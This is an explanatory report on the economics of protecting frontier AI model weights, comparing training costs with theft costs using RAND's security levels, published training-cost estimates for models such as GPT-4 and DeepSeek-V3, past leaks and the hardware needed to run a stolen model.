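# The gap between training a model and copying it as a reason to guard AI model weights

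## Why model weights are singled out for protection

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model acquires through training, and the model's code produces nothing useful without them. Producing the weights of a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, while copying them costs about as much as copying any other large file. This difference is a main reason that security standards for AI developers concentrate on weights and that a US export rule of January 2025 covered weights as well as chips.

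People often summarize the case for guarding model weights by saying that training is expensive and theft is cheap. This summary combines several claims about money, hardware and security, some much better supported than others. Assessing them separately requires some idea of what a model is.

### What a trained model consists of

A language model takes in text and produces a probability for every possible next token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. A computer calculates these probabilities by turning the input tokens into lists of numbers and putting the lists through a long series of multiplications and additions. The architecture specifies how many layers of operations there are, how wide each layer is, and what order they come in. The weights are the particular numbers that the computer multiplies by or adds in these operations.

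Suppose a model predicts the price of a flat from its floor area with the formula price = w × area + b. The formula is the architecture, and w and b are the weights. Somebody who knows the formula but not w and b cannot use it to predict prices. A frontier model also has an architecture and weights, but it has hundreds of billions of weights or more instead of two.

A training run is the computation that produces a model's weights. The computer starts with random weights, predicts the next token in a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the actual token, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, on thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months. During inference, which comes after training, the weights stay fixed and the computer works through the model's layers once for each token of output.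 The developer has to pay for the whole training run before the model is useful, whereas a user pays only for the tokens they want.

After training, the model's weights are stored on disk. At two bytes per weight, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on a consumer drive and takes about four and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The copy is identical to the original, so with the same software it does everything the original does.

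Some developers rely on weights being easy to copy. Meta, Google, Mistral and others have published open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download from the internet, as the US telecommunications agency NTIA describes in its report on open models. People who download the weights can run the model and, as Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) point out, fine-tune it, or train it further on their own data, "without the prohibitive expense of pretraining". The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private, but a thief who obtains them is in much the same position as someone who downloads an open model.

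### RAND's case for guarding the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, makes the argument most fully. Sella Nevo and five colleagues interviewed 32 experts for it, including government security specialists and senior staff of frontier AI companies. The chapter on scope gives two reasons for focusing on weights among the many things worth stealing from an AI developer. The first concerns what an attacker gains, and the second concerns what a defender can manage.

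An attacker who steals a model's weights gets the benefit of every costly input to training. RAND lists these inputs as computing power (thousands of processor-years for OpenAI's GPT-4), training data (rumoured to be more than ten terabytes for the same model) and the improvements in method that the developer worked out along the way. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Producing equivalent weights without copying them requires assembling all of these inputs, while someone who has the file needs only the architecture and enough hardware for inference.

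The hardware for running a stolen model looked cheap, with RAND putting the cost of inference at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens. At that rate, the $78 million reportedly spent on training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 12 trillion words. (The report converts its figure to "roughly $0.0065 per word", which must be a slip for a thousand words. Taken literally, it would make inference a thousand times more expensive and the argument considerably weaker.) These figures are from 2024 and both costs have changed since, but only a very large shift would make light use of a stolen model cost anything like a training run.

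RAND concedes that developers can hardly keep a model's architecture secret, and adds that an attacker might infer it from the structure of the weights. A thief who runs the model on their own machines also avoids the developer's monitoring and can train away the safeguards.

Model weights are more practical for a company to protect than architectures or training data. An architecture is a small amount of information that an engineer can remember, and many engineers need to know it to do their jobs. Training data often comes from public websites or commercial brokers, so the developer never had exclusive control of it. Weights run to terabytes, which makes an unauthorised transfer slow and easier to spot. Few people need to read them, because customers and researchers can use the model through an interface that returns answers without revealing the weights. RAND therefore recommends keeping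 all copies on a small number of monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and hardening the interfaces against copying.

Two years later, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied the same framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and participants in the study's workshop thought that some of the most important ones could leak through an overheard phone call. A thief would also need chips, data and engineers to use them. A weight file, by contrast, is one object in a known place, and it gives its holder a working model at once.

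Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge certain insights to be, in some respects, more valuable strategically than any single model, because a better training method improves every model its owner builds from then on. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a thief would learn little about research and development from the weights alone, though he suspects that an attacker who can reach the weights has probably taken many of the company's research secrets too. Weights still get priority, even if they are not the most valuable thing an AI company owns, because they are unusual in being at once valuable, immediately usable, and concentrated enough to guard.

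RAND's argument excludes models whose weights nobody considers critical to secure, and RAND sees no value in guarding copies of a model that the developer has already published. How much security a model deserves depends partly on whether comparable capabilities are already available by other means, and RAND acknowledges a lively debate about whether some models need securing at all. Others often omit these conditions when they repeat the argument. VentureBeat summarised the 2023 interim version of the report as claiming that a malicious actor with the weights could use the full model at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it. That is true for modest use, but the fraction may not be tiny for someone who wants to serve millions of users or run thousands of copies around the clock.

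### The argument as five premises

Laid out step by step, the case runs as follows.

1. Training a frontier model is expensive.
2. Obtaining a copy of its weights is cheap by comparison.
3. A copy is usable: whoever holds it can run the model at an affordable cost.
4. No other route to an equal model is nearly as cheap as copying.
5. A developer can guard the weights well enough to make copying much harder.

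Premises 1 and 2 establish the difference in cost, but they don't by themselves give anyone a reason to act. The argument needs premise 3 because theft would do little harm if a copy were useless outside the developer's data centre. It needs premise 4 because a rival who could get an equal model cheaply in some other way would simply do that if the weights were guarded. The first four premises describe a danger, and premise 5 turns that description into a recommendation.

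The evidence for these premises is uneven. Premise 1 was uncontroversial for the largest models of 2024. Open-weight models strongly support premise 3, since thousands of people with no connection to Meta run Meta's models.

Premise 2 is easier to misread. The relevant comparison is between the cost of training and the cost of the break-in. Duplicating a file costs almost nothing, but a thief first has to reach it, and breaking into a well-defended company can cost a great deal.

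The 2024 report gives Premise 4 the least attention, saying only that reproduction requires all the original inputs. It is also the premise that will stop holding soonest. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) starts from the observation that the cost of reproducing a capability tends to fall once somebody has demonstrated it.

On premise 5, RAND is more cautious than citations of it suggest. In its scope chapter, it claims only that weights are easier to guard than architectures or data, not that they are easy to guard. The report lists 38 ways to attack them, from password guessing to military takeover, and defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. The fifth level, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states, was not achievable when the report came out. The experts disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought that measures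 designed against criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees would suffice against everybody, while others held that no system could seriously hinder a leading state that had made the theft a priority. They even disagreed about the measure that relies most directly on the size of the file, a cap on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Some considered it excellent and nearly painless prevention, while others thought it ineffective and ruinous for legitimate use.

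The five premises explain why a thief would want the weights and why the owner would want to stop him, but the same is true of any expensive trade secret, and none of the premises mentions danger. The public's reason to care has to come from what the model can do in the wrong hands. Jason Clinton, then chief information security officer of the AI company Anthropic, told VentureBeat that he spent almost half his time thinking about how to protect one terabyte-sized file, and that the company worried less about its intellectual property than about the proliferation of a powerful technology. Both concerns call for the same security measures, but cheaper training affects them differently. A company loses less from a theft if competitors could soon have built the same thing, but that doesn't make the public any safer.

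### The cost gap

Three quantities make the argument precise enough to test.

- The **reproduction cost, R**, is what another actor would have to spend at a given date to make a model of equal capability without the original weights.
- The **theft cost, S**, is what an attacker spends to obtain a copy of the weights, including failed attempts.
- The **running cost, U**, is what anyone who holds the weights spends on inference to use the model at the scale wanted.

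The **cost gap** is R − S, the cost of training an equal model minus the cost of stealing the existing one. An actor who wants to use a model and does not have it can train an equal one for R + U or steal it for S + U, where U is the running cost. Since U is the same either way, theft is the better route on cost alone whenever S is smaller than R. U still affects whether the actor can afford to use the model at all.

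As a running example, suppose retraining a model costs $200 million (R) and stealing its weights costs $10 million (S). The cost gap is $190 million, and theft costs one twentieth as much as retraining. A thief who plans to spend a few million dollars on inference saves nearly all of what he would otherwise have spent on training and running the model. If he plans to spend $1 billion on inference, he still saves $190 million, but that is less than a sixth of what training and running the model would have cost him.

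R depends on who is training the model and when. OpenAI reportedly spent $78 million on GPT-4, using the chips and methods available at the time. Someone trying to match GPT-4 years later would have better chips, better methods and the knowledge that it can be done, so their R would differ. The developer's own spending is at best a first estimate of R, and it gets less accurate every year.

S is harder to estimate. In the simplest model, each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and the attacker keeps trying until one works, so the expected cost is c / p. If each attempt costs $1 million and has a one in ten chance of success, the expected cost is the $10 million in the example. Better security raises c and lowers p. This model ignores the chance that a failed attempt alerts the defender, which would lower p for later attempts.

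The cost of stealing model weights also depends on who is stealing them. RAND notes that unknown software flaws, which many break-ins rely on, sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million each. But a state with a large intelligence service already has a stock of such flaws and employs people who know how to use them, so one more operation costs it far less than building the capability from scratch. An ordinary criminal group, if it could steal the weights at all, might spend more on the theft than it would on training a model, while a leading intelligence agency might spend much less.

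If the first thief publishes a model's weights, everyone after him can get them for the cost of a download, so only one actor has to pay the full cost of stealing them. The cost of retraining the model does not fall this way unless an actor who retrains it publishes the result too.

### Films, medicines and enriched uranium

Model weights, like many other goods, are expensive to make and cheap to copy. A studio may spend $200 million on a film that a viewer can duplicate for nothing, and a new medicine takes years of trials although a competent chemist can often make the molecule for little. Unlike a film, weights are of little use without costly equipment. Societies protect films and medicines mainly through copyright and patents, which let the owner sue anybody who sells copies. This works tolerably well because sellers have to be visible to find buyers. A government that runs a stolen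 model on its own servers doesn't sell copies, and it could ignore a foreign court order. Protecting weights from such a government therefore depends on guards and secrecy rather than the law.

The vocabulary of weight security comes more from arms control than from copyright. Clinton spoke of non-proliferation. In a post that VentureBeat reported, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, complained about policymakers who treat weights "like munitions rather than a medium". The natural comparison is with enriched uranium, and it partly holds, because enrichment takes a large industrial plant that few actors can build, and stealing the product saves a thief from building one.

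Model weights differ from enriched uranium in that they can be copied. A thief who takes a kilogram of uranium leaves its owner a kilogram short, and the owner can discover this by weighing the stock. An intruder can copy model weights without altering the original, so the theft may go unnoticed, as SecurityWeek observes. Stolen uranium is also limited in quantity. Two buyers must divide it, ten bombs need ten times as much as one, and the police can take it back. Stolen weights can be copied repeatedly at no cost, and police who raid a thief can't be sure they have seized every copy. Safeguards on uranium can therefore succeed on the whole despite a small theft, whereas a single theft of the complete weights is enough to defeat the safeguards on them.

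Enriched uranium has to be guarded for longer than model weights. Uranium enriched in the 1960s would work just as well in a bomb today. A model that led the field two years ago may now have equals that anyone can download, and once it does, there is little reason to steal its weights.

### The record of leaks and thefts

According to RAND's report, one leading model had certainly leaked beyond recall by 2024, and a second arguably had. The clear case is Meta's language model LLaMA. Meta had offered the weights to researchers who applied for them, and in March 2023 a copy appeared online for anyone to take. In the second case, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed in January 2024 that a model had leaked, and he blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Press reports placed that model near GPT-4 in performance. Nobody had to break in for either leak, because the files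 got out through people who had permission to hold them. The thefts therefore cost almost nothing, and the cases are little evidence of what it would cost to get past a serious defence. Meta's secret also lost its value quickly, since by July 2023 the company was itself publishing the weights of the successor, Llama 2.

The International AI Safety Report, an evidence review prepared for governments by an international group of experts, recorded no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. That can be right only if theft covers break-ins but not leaks like LLaMA's.

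The absence of publicly confirmed weight thefts is weak evidence that weights are safe. The owner of copied weights may never find out, and an owner who does has reasons to keep quiet. RAND adds that most intrusions by sophisticated groups go on for years before anyone discovers them, and that many of the national security experts it consulted said the vast majority of the most serious state operations they knew of had never become public. In place of confirmed weight thefts, the report lists many related cases. Attackers took source code from Microsoft and trade secrets from Google, and they got into American intelligence agencies and the Iranian nuclear programme. All of these targets had more experience of hostile states than a young AI company has. It is reasonable to infer that AI developers are vulnerable too, but any figure for S, including the $10 million in the example, is a guess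 about events that nobody has publicly documented.

Specialists still act on that inference. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research which steps in AI security mattered most. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked first. Hardware that protects weights and other sensitive components while they are in use ranked fourth, and a tamper-proof module built specifically to hold weights ranked eighth. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI laboratories, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit if others adopt the recommendations.

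## What a thief avoids paying

Someone who copies a model's finished weights pays none of what the developer spent to produce them, and a published training cost usually covers only part of that spending. The developer pays for chips and electricity during the final training run, and before that for smaller experiments and failed runs. It also employs researchers and engineers throughout, gathers and cleans data, and often trains the model further after the main run.

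### The final run

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates what developers spent on the final training runs of 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023. Each was among the ten models with the most training compute when it came out. Most of the team worked at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

Their preferred method starts from the fact that a company still owns its chips after a run, although the chips have lost value because better ones have appeared. The team assumed that a chip keeps about 72% of its value from one year to the next. The cost of a run is then roughly the value that its chips lose while they work on it:

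cost of run ≈ value of one chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the annual rate at which chips lose value. A chip's value includes its share of the servers and network, but not electricity. If a company runs 10,000 chips worth $30,000 each for 100 days, it uses 24 million chip-hours. The chips lose about $26 million of their $300 million value, so the run costs that much plus electricity.

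For GPT-4 this method gives $40 million. Acquiring the hardware cost an estimated $800 million, 20 times as much. A second method multiplies the chip-hours by the price of renting such chips from a cloud provider. Its results are about twice as high on average, which is consistent with the $78 million that RAND quotes for GPT-4. A company pays about $40 million if it will keep its chips busy afterwards, or about $78 million if it rents them. An actor who can't rent chips and has no other use for them would have to spend the full $800 million.

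AI chips made up 44% of the cost of an average final training run, the rest of the servers 29%, the network between servers 17%, and energy 9%. The total cost grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), and estimates based on rental prices gave nearly the same rate. Cottier and colleagues extrapolated from GPT-4 and expected the most expensive publicly announced model to cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

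Later estimates roughly fit that trend. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, and put the rental price at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of those ranges gives about $400 million. Growth of 2.4 times a year from GPT-4's $40 million would give about $220 million by then, or twice that at rental prices. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, put the data, computing power and staff for a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, gives a figure of the same order of magnitude for 2026 and $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027, though these figures rest partly on a consultancy's projections.

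The rise has not been steady. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI explains in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*. A newer and better model can therefore have a cheaper final training run than its predecessor.

The $200 million in the running example is a plausible price for such a run. Epoch AI estimates the full annual cost of a large US data centre, including buildings and power, at $8.5 million per megawatt. At that rate, $200 million pays for 100 megawatts of capacity for about 12 weeks.

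### Experiments, failed runs and unreleased models

Before a company commits tens of thousands of chips to a final run, it tries out ideas on smaller models, generates artificial training data, and trains models that it never releases. Epoch AI estimated how much OpenAI spent on this work and on final runs in 2024, when it rented nearly all its computing power. According to press reports of documents that investors had seen, OpenAI's bill included $3 billion for training and $1 billion toward research compute, whose cost it was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI bought $2 billion of research compute in 2024 and spent $5 billion on research and development. The final runs of the models that OpenAI released or announced from spring 2024 to spring 2025 account for about $500 million of that.

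The split is uncertain because the documents date from September 2024 and used projections for the last quarter. Spreading the research cost over three years instead of two would raise the total to $6 billion and lower the final runs' share from about 10% to 8%.

The result might also have been peculiar to one company. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) therefore repeated the exercise for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that had to disclose their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. For the final runs, Denain and Wu divided each model's training compute, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP), by the number of operations a chip performs in an hour of real use. They multiplied the resulting chip-hours by a rent of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

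| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. The percentages also measure spending rather than computation. Chips sit idle more often during research, while engineers debug a failed job or wait for the next one, so research accounts for a smaller share of computation than of spending.

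These results imply that a company uses four to ten times as much compute on research as on final runs. Cottier and colleagues had assumed much less, putting the total compute for a model at 1.2 to 4 times that of its final run. Part of the difference comes from what each team counted. The earlier range covers the experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning behind one model, while the later figures cover everything the company tried that year, including basic research and groundwork for future models. A thief who takes one model's weights saves only the cost of the work that went into that model. Dividing a company's whole research budget by its final runs therefore exaggerates the thief's savings, though nobody outside the company can say by how much.

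OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. That is roughly seven times what it spent on research and inference together in 2024, so the 2024 proportions may not hold for a budget of that size.

### Staff, data and reinforcement learning

Cottier and colleagues estimated the full cost of developing four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. With company shares counted as pay, staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total, hardware for 47% to 64%, and energy for 2% to 6%. Excluding the shares lowers the staff portion to between a fifth and a third. Hardware for the whole of GPT-4's development cost $90 million, more than double the cost of the final training run.

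The staff figures are rough. For most of the models, the team counted the contributors named on the paper (284 for GPT-4) and guessed that each had spent between 5% and 80% of their working time on the model, at a typical annual cost of $330,000 per person. They warned against projecting the shares onto later models. Still, the staff are expensive, and a thief doesn't have to hire them.

The cost of acquiring data is the hardest part to estimate. Cottier and colleagues left it out, so their totals are too low.

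Reinforcement learning has since become more important. In this stage, which follows the main training run, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the main run, including this one. Each operation in reinforcement learning costs more than one in ordinary training, because generating the attempts uses the chips less efficiently.

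Published prices for the reinforcement learning stage are low. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, reports that reinforcement learning for MiniMax-M1 took three weeks on 512 chips and cost $530,000. OpenAI has not published a price for its 2024 reasoning models, and Epoch AI could only assume that the extra training took between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the underlying model. At 30%, it would be a substantial part of the total training cost.

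### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.576 million figure

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeek-V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the model performed about as well as leading closed models such as GPT-4o and cost $5.576 million to train. DeepSeek calculated this cost by multiplying the chip-hours used by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market.

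| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The chip-hours are believable. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token, and training takes about six operations per active weight per token. For 14.8 trillion tokens, that comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Doing this in 2.66 million chip-hours means each chip ran at about 23% of its peak speed for the low-precision arithmetic that DeepSeek used, well within the 15% to 35% that Denain and Wu consider normal. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts a similar 2.5 million chip-hours from general formulas for training compute.

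V3 was also cheap to train compared with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) rates as no better than V3. Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours on somewhat better chips. At $2 per chip-hour, its run would have cost about $62 million, 11 times as much as DeepSeek's.

The figure leaves out most of the programme. DeepSeek's researchers stated that it excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries. The 5,000 chip-hours listed for post-training cannot be the full amount either. The researchers improved V3's reasoning by training it on the outputs of another of their models, from the R1 series, and 5,000 chip-hours is far too little to have produced that model as well. The final run never had to return to an earlier saved version, so no failed attempts added to the cost. A less practised team might have had to pay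 for some.

Much of the press coverage a month later dropped these qualifications. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry, called the headline figure of $6 million wrong and compared it to quoting the price of one part as the price of the whole product. They estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million to operate them. They were confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history. A team had also spent several months developing one of the techniques that made V3 cheap, a way of compressing what the model keeps in memory as it reads.

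The estimate of $1.6 billion comes from the firm's own model of who owns which chips, which outsiders can't check in full. It also covers more than the training of one model. Patel and colleagues note that DeepSeek shares its chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it, and that both use them for trading and inference as well as research. The servers also outlast any one model. At the depreciation rate Cottier and colleagues use, $1.6 billion of new servers loses about $450 million of value in a year, and that loss is spread over everything the two companies do.

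V3's own programme must therefore have cost more than $5.6 million and much less than $1.6 billion. At the other three companies, final runs used between a tenth and a quarter of research compute. The same ratios would put V3's programme at roughly $25 million to $60 million before salaries, though DeepSeek may not resemble those companies. Patel and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had about 20,000 H800 and H100 chips. If all of these had run for a year, V3's official training would have used less than 2% of their time.

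The developers of other open models have since become warier of quoting a single price. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open family of models, instead gives the length of each stage in days, because the hours of main training leave out the later stages and the repeated testing between them. In one later stage, the team tried four settings in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours, to keep the best. The schedule reflects a recipe the team had already settled on and includes no time for new research ideas. Anyone who repeats known work would face a similar schedule. *Buy versus Build an LLM* puts the cost of training the 32-billion-weight successor, Olmo 3.1, at about $2.75 million.

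### DeepSeek-R1 and the $294,000 figure

DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in January 2025 without saying what it cost to train. Patel and colleagues thought the omission was deliberate and suggested that a true figure would have revealed that DeepSeek had more chips than it wanted to admit. The company published a cost in September, with the version of its paper that appeared in *Nature*. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* predicted renewed debate over China's place in AI.

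The revised *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) again multiplies chip-hours by $2. The team trained a preliminary model, R1-Zero, for 198 hours on 512 H800 chips, and then R1 itself for 80 hours on the same number of chips. Creating training data took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000. If this is right, the official runs needed far less computing power than Patel and colleagues had supposed.

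*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team started from the base version of V3 rather than from random weights. Reinforcement learning then raised R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition for US school students from 15.6% to 77.9%. The $294,000 training cost covered that improvement, not the language, knowledge and programming skill that V3 already had. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the cost of the base model at about $6 million, while The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* notes estimates ranging from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars.

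The $294,000 also leaves out earlier trials on a smaller model, which DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips, and the wages of the people who checked examples of the model's reasoning by hand. Still, the two DeepSeek prices don't really conflict with the larger estimates. R1's last stage cost a few hundred thousand dollars, and the official runs for V3 and R1 together cost just under $6 million. The research that made both possible cost some unknown multiple of that, and one file of R1's weights contains the result of all three.

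### The cost gap for different rivals

In the running example, retraining costs $200 million and theft costs $10 million. Suppose the $200 million covers only the final run, and the whole programme behind the model cost $1 billion. If a rival would have to repeat the whole programme, the gap is $990 million, and theft costs a hundredth as much as reproduction instead of a twentieth.

Few rivals are in exactly that position. A thief skips the whole programme. A follower who knows what worked can skip the failed experiments, but still has to pay for the run. Most rivals know part of the recipe and have to work out the rest. If F is the cost of the final run, P is the cost of the programme including that run, and k is the share of the earlier research that a particular rival has to repeat, then

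R = F + k × (P − F)

| Rival | k | R | Cost gap if theft costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the full recipe | 0 | $200 million | $190 million |
| Has to repeat a quarter of the research | 0.25 | $400 million | $390 million |
| Has to repeat all of it | 1 | $1 billion | $990 million |

Denain and Wu list several ways for followers to lower k. They can read publications, pick up rumours, train on text that a leading model has written, or study how the model behaves. Even knowing that something is possible helps them decide where to look. If followers skipped most of the research, final runs should take up a larger share of their budgets than of OpenAI's. MiniMax fits that prediction and Z.ai doesn't, but with only three companies and wide margins of error, the test is weak evidence. It does suggest that k is seldom close to zero, since Z.ai was well behind the frontier and still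 spent about seven dollars on other research compute for every dollar on final runs.

Access to chips can matter more than any of these sums. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem had never been money but the bans on shipping advanced chips to China. For an actor who can't obtain a training cluster at any price, R has no meaningful upper limit, and copying the weights removes the need for a cluster.

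If theft costs $10 million, stealing the model is cheaper than developing it for every rival in the table. The differences between rivals start to matter when good security makes theft expensive. If stealing the weights cost $300 million, a rival with the full recipe would save $100 million by training the model itself, while a rival that had to repeat all the research would save $700 million by stealing it. A developer that keeps its research secret therefore makes its weights more attractive to steal, and needs to secure them better than a developer that publishes its methods.

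## What a thief still has to pay

The $10 million for theft in the running example was a guess and needs some support. A thief also needs hardware, software and people to run the stolen model. The costs of stealing and running it both depend on who he is and what he wants it for.

### Theft cost by attacker and defence

RAND sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity (OC) by the people, time and money behind them, and defines a matching security level (SL) for each. A developer at SL3, for instance, can probably stop attacks at OC3 and below. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the same scale in 2026.

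| Class | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget for the operation | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers working alone | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
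| OC4 | Leading state-backed groups | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 leading specialists, years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The table gives a rough way to estimate S from the level of defence. Against a developer at a given level, an attacker probably needs an operation from the next class up. An attempt would then cost up to $1 million at SL2, $10 million at SL3 and $1 billion at SL4. The running example therefore fits a developer at SL3. Retraining costs $200 million in that example, so a thief who succeeds at the first attempt saves at least $190 million. At SL4, a thief who needed the full OC5 budget would spend $800 million more than retraining costs.

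RAND chose these budgets to mark points along a continuous scale, not by measuring what attacks cost. They cover only the operation itself and exclude the infrastructure and legal protection that a state already has. Ten million dollars spread over 100 people for a year is $100,000 each, which barely pays their salaries.

The chance of success matters as much as the budget. By the c / p formula, if each attempt costs $10 million and succeeds one time in 20, the expected cost of a successful theft is $200 million, the same as retraining. A persistent state could still defeat a defence that good. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable countries can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. With 20 independent attempts on the same model, one of them would have a 64% chance of getting the weights at least once.

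For an insider, S may be close to zero. Insiders have far less money than a criminal syndicate but often already have access, and RAND puts them in OC3 because stopping them takes about as much investment as stopping a syndicate. Developers also keep weights in several places, for training, research, internal use and public service, and sometimes on a customer's premises. A thief needs only one copy, so S depends on the least protected one. RAND's analysis mostly assumes that the thief is foreign. A company is considerably harder to protect if its own government is willing to act against it at home.

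### Security spending and the cost gap

S is uncertain, but a developer can raise it. RAND's benchmarks require two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and the cost and effort rise steeply with each level. From SL4 upwards, the developer also gives up a good deal of convenience and productivity. A developer has limited influence over R, which depends largely on the chips and methods available to its rivals, but it decides how much to spend on making theft difficult. Governments can influence that decision through rules or direct help. The cost gap is therefore partly a policy choice, and in the running example, moving from SL3 to SL4 could eliminate it for a thief who had to pay the full OC5 budget.

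Developers have to make much of this choice years in advance. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the requirements with the longest lead times, such as constructing facilities and procuring hardware. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, says in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only way. IAPS also warns that the AI data centres now under construction are not on track to withstand attacks by the most capable states. If that is right, developers and their suppliers are already setting S for the models of the next few years.

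SL5, the highest security level, has become more attainable since 2024, when RAND judged it impossible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes SL5 facilities designed to run trained models and concludes that developers could build them today with proven technologies. The facilities would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company that serves millions of customers over the internet could hardly accept those limits. It would also have to protect the copies in its training and research systems.

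### Hardware for a model of frontier size

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, can stand in for a stolen model because its weights are public. It has 2.8 trillion weights and was the largest open-weight model at its release. In *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run*, written for DigitalOcean, a cloud company that rents out AI hardware, Dugan (2026) works out the hardware needed to run it.

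The main requirement is memory. K3 uses only about 104 billion weights for any one token, but different tokens use different weights, so all its weights must fit in the memory of the accelerators, the specialised chips that run the model. At four bits per weight, they take up 1.4 terabytes. The files that Hyperstack, another cloud company, downloaded came to 1.56 terabytes, probably because some weights take more than four bits. Serving a single user takes another 60 to 75 gigabytes for working memory and overhead.

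One Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model has to be spread over many chips. *Kimi K3*, a guide from the makers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, lists setups with 8 Nvidia B300s, 16 H200s or 32 H100s. It also lists one with 32 Huawei Ascend A3 cards, an option for buyers who can't get the best Nvidia chips because of US export controls.

| Set-up for Kimi K3 | Accelerators | Rent per hour | Rent per year |
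|---|---|---|---|
| One server of recent AMD chips (MI350X) | 8 | $38 | $330,000 |
| Four servers of older Nvidia chips (H100) | 32 | $64 | $560,000 |
| Cluster of the size Moonshot recommends for production | 64 | $305 | $2.7 million |

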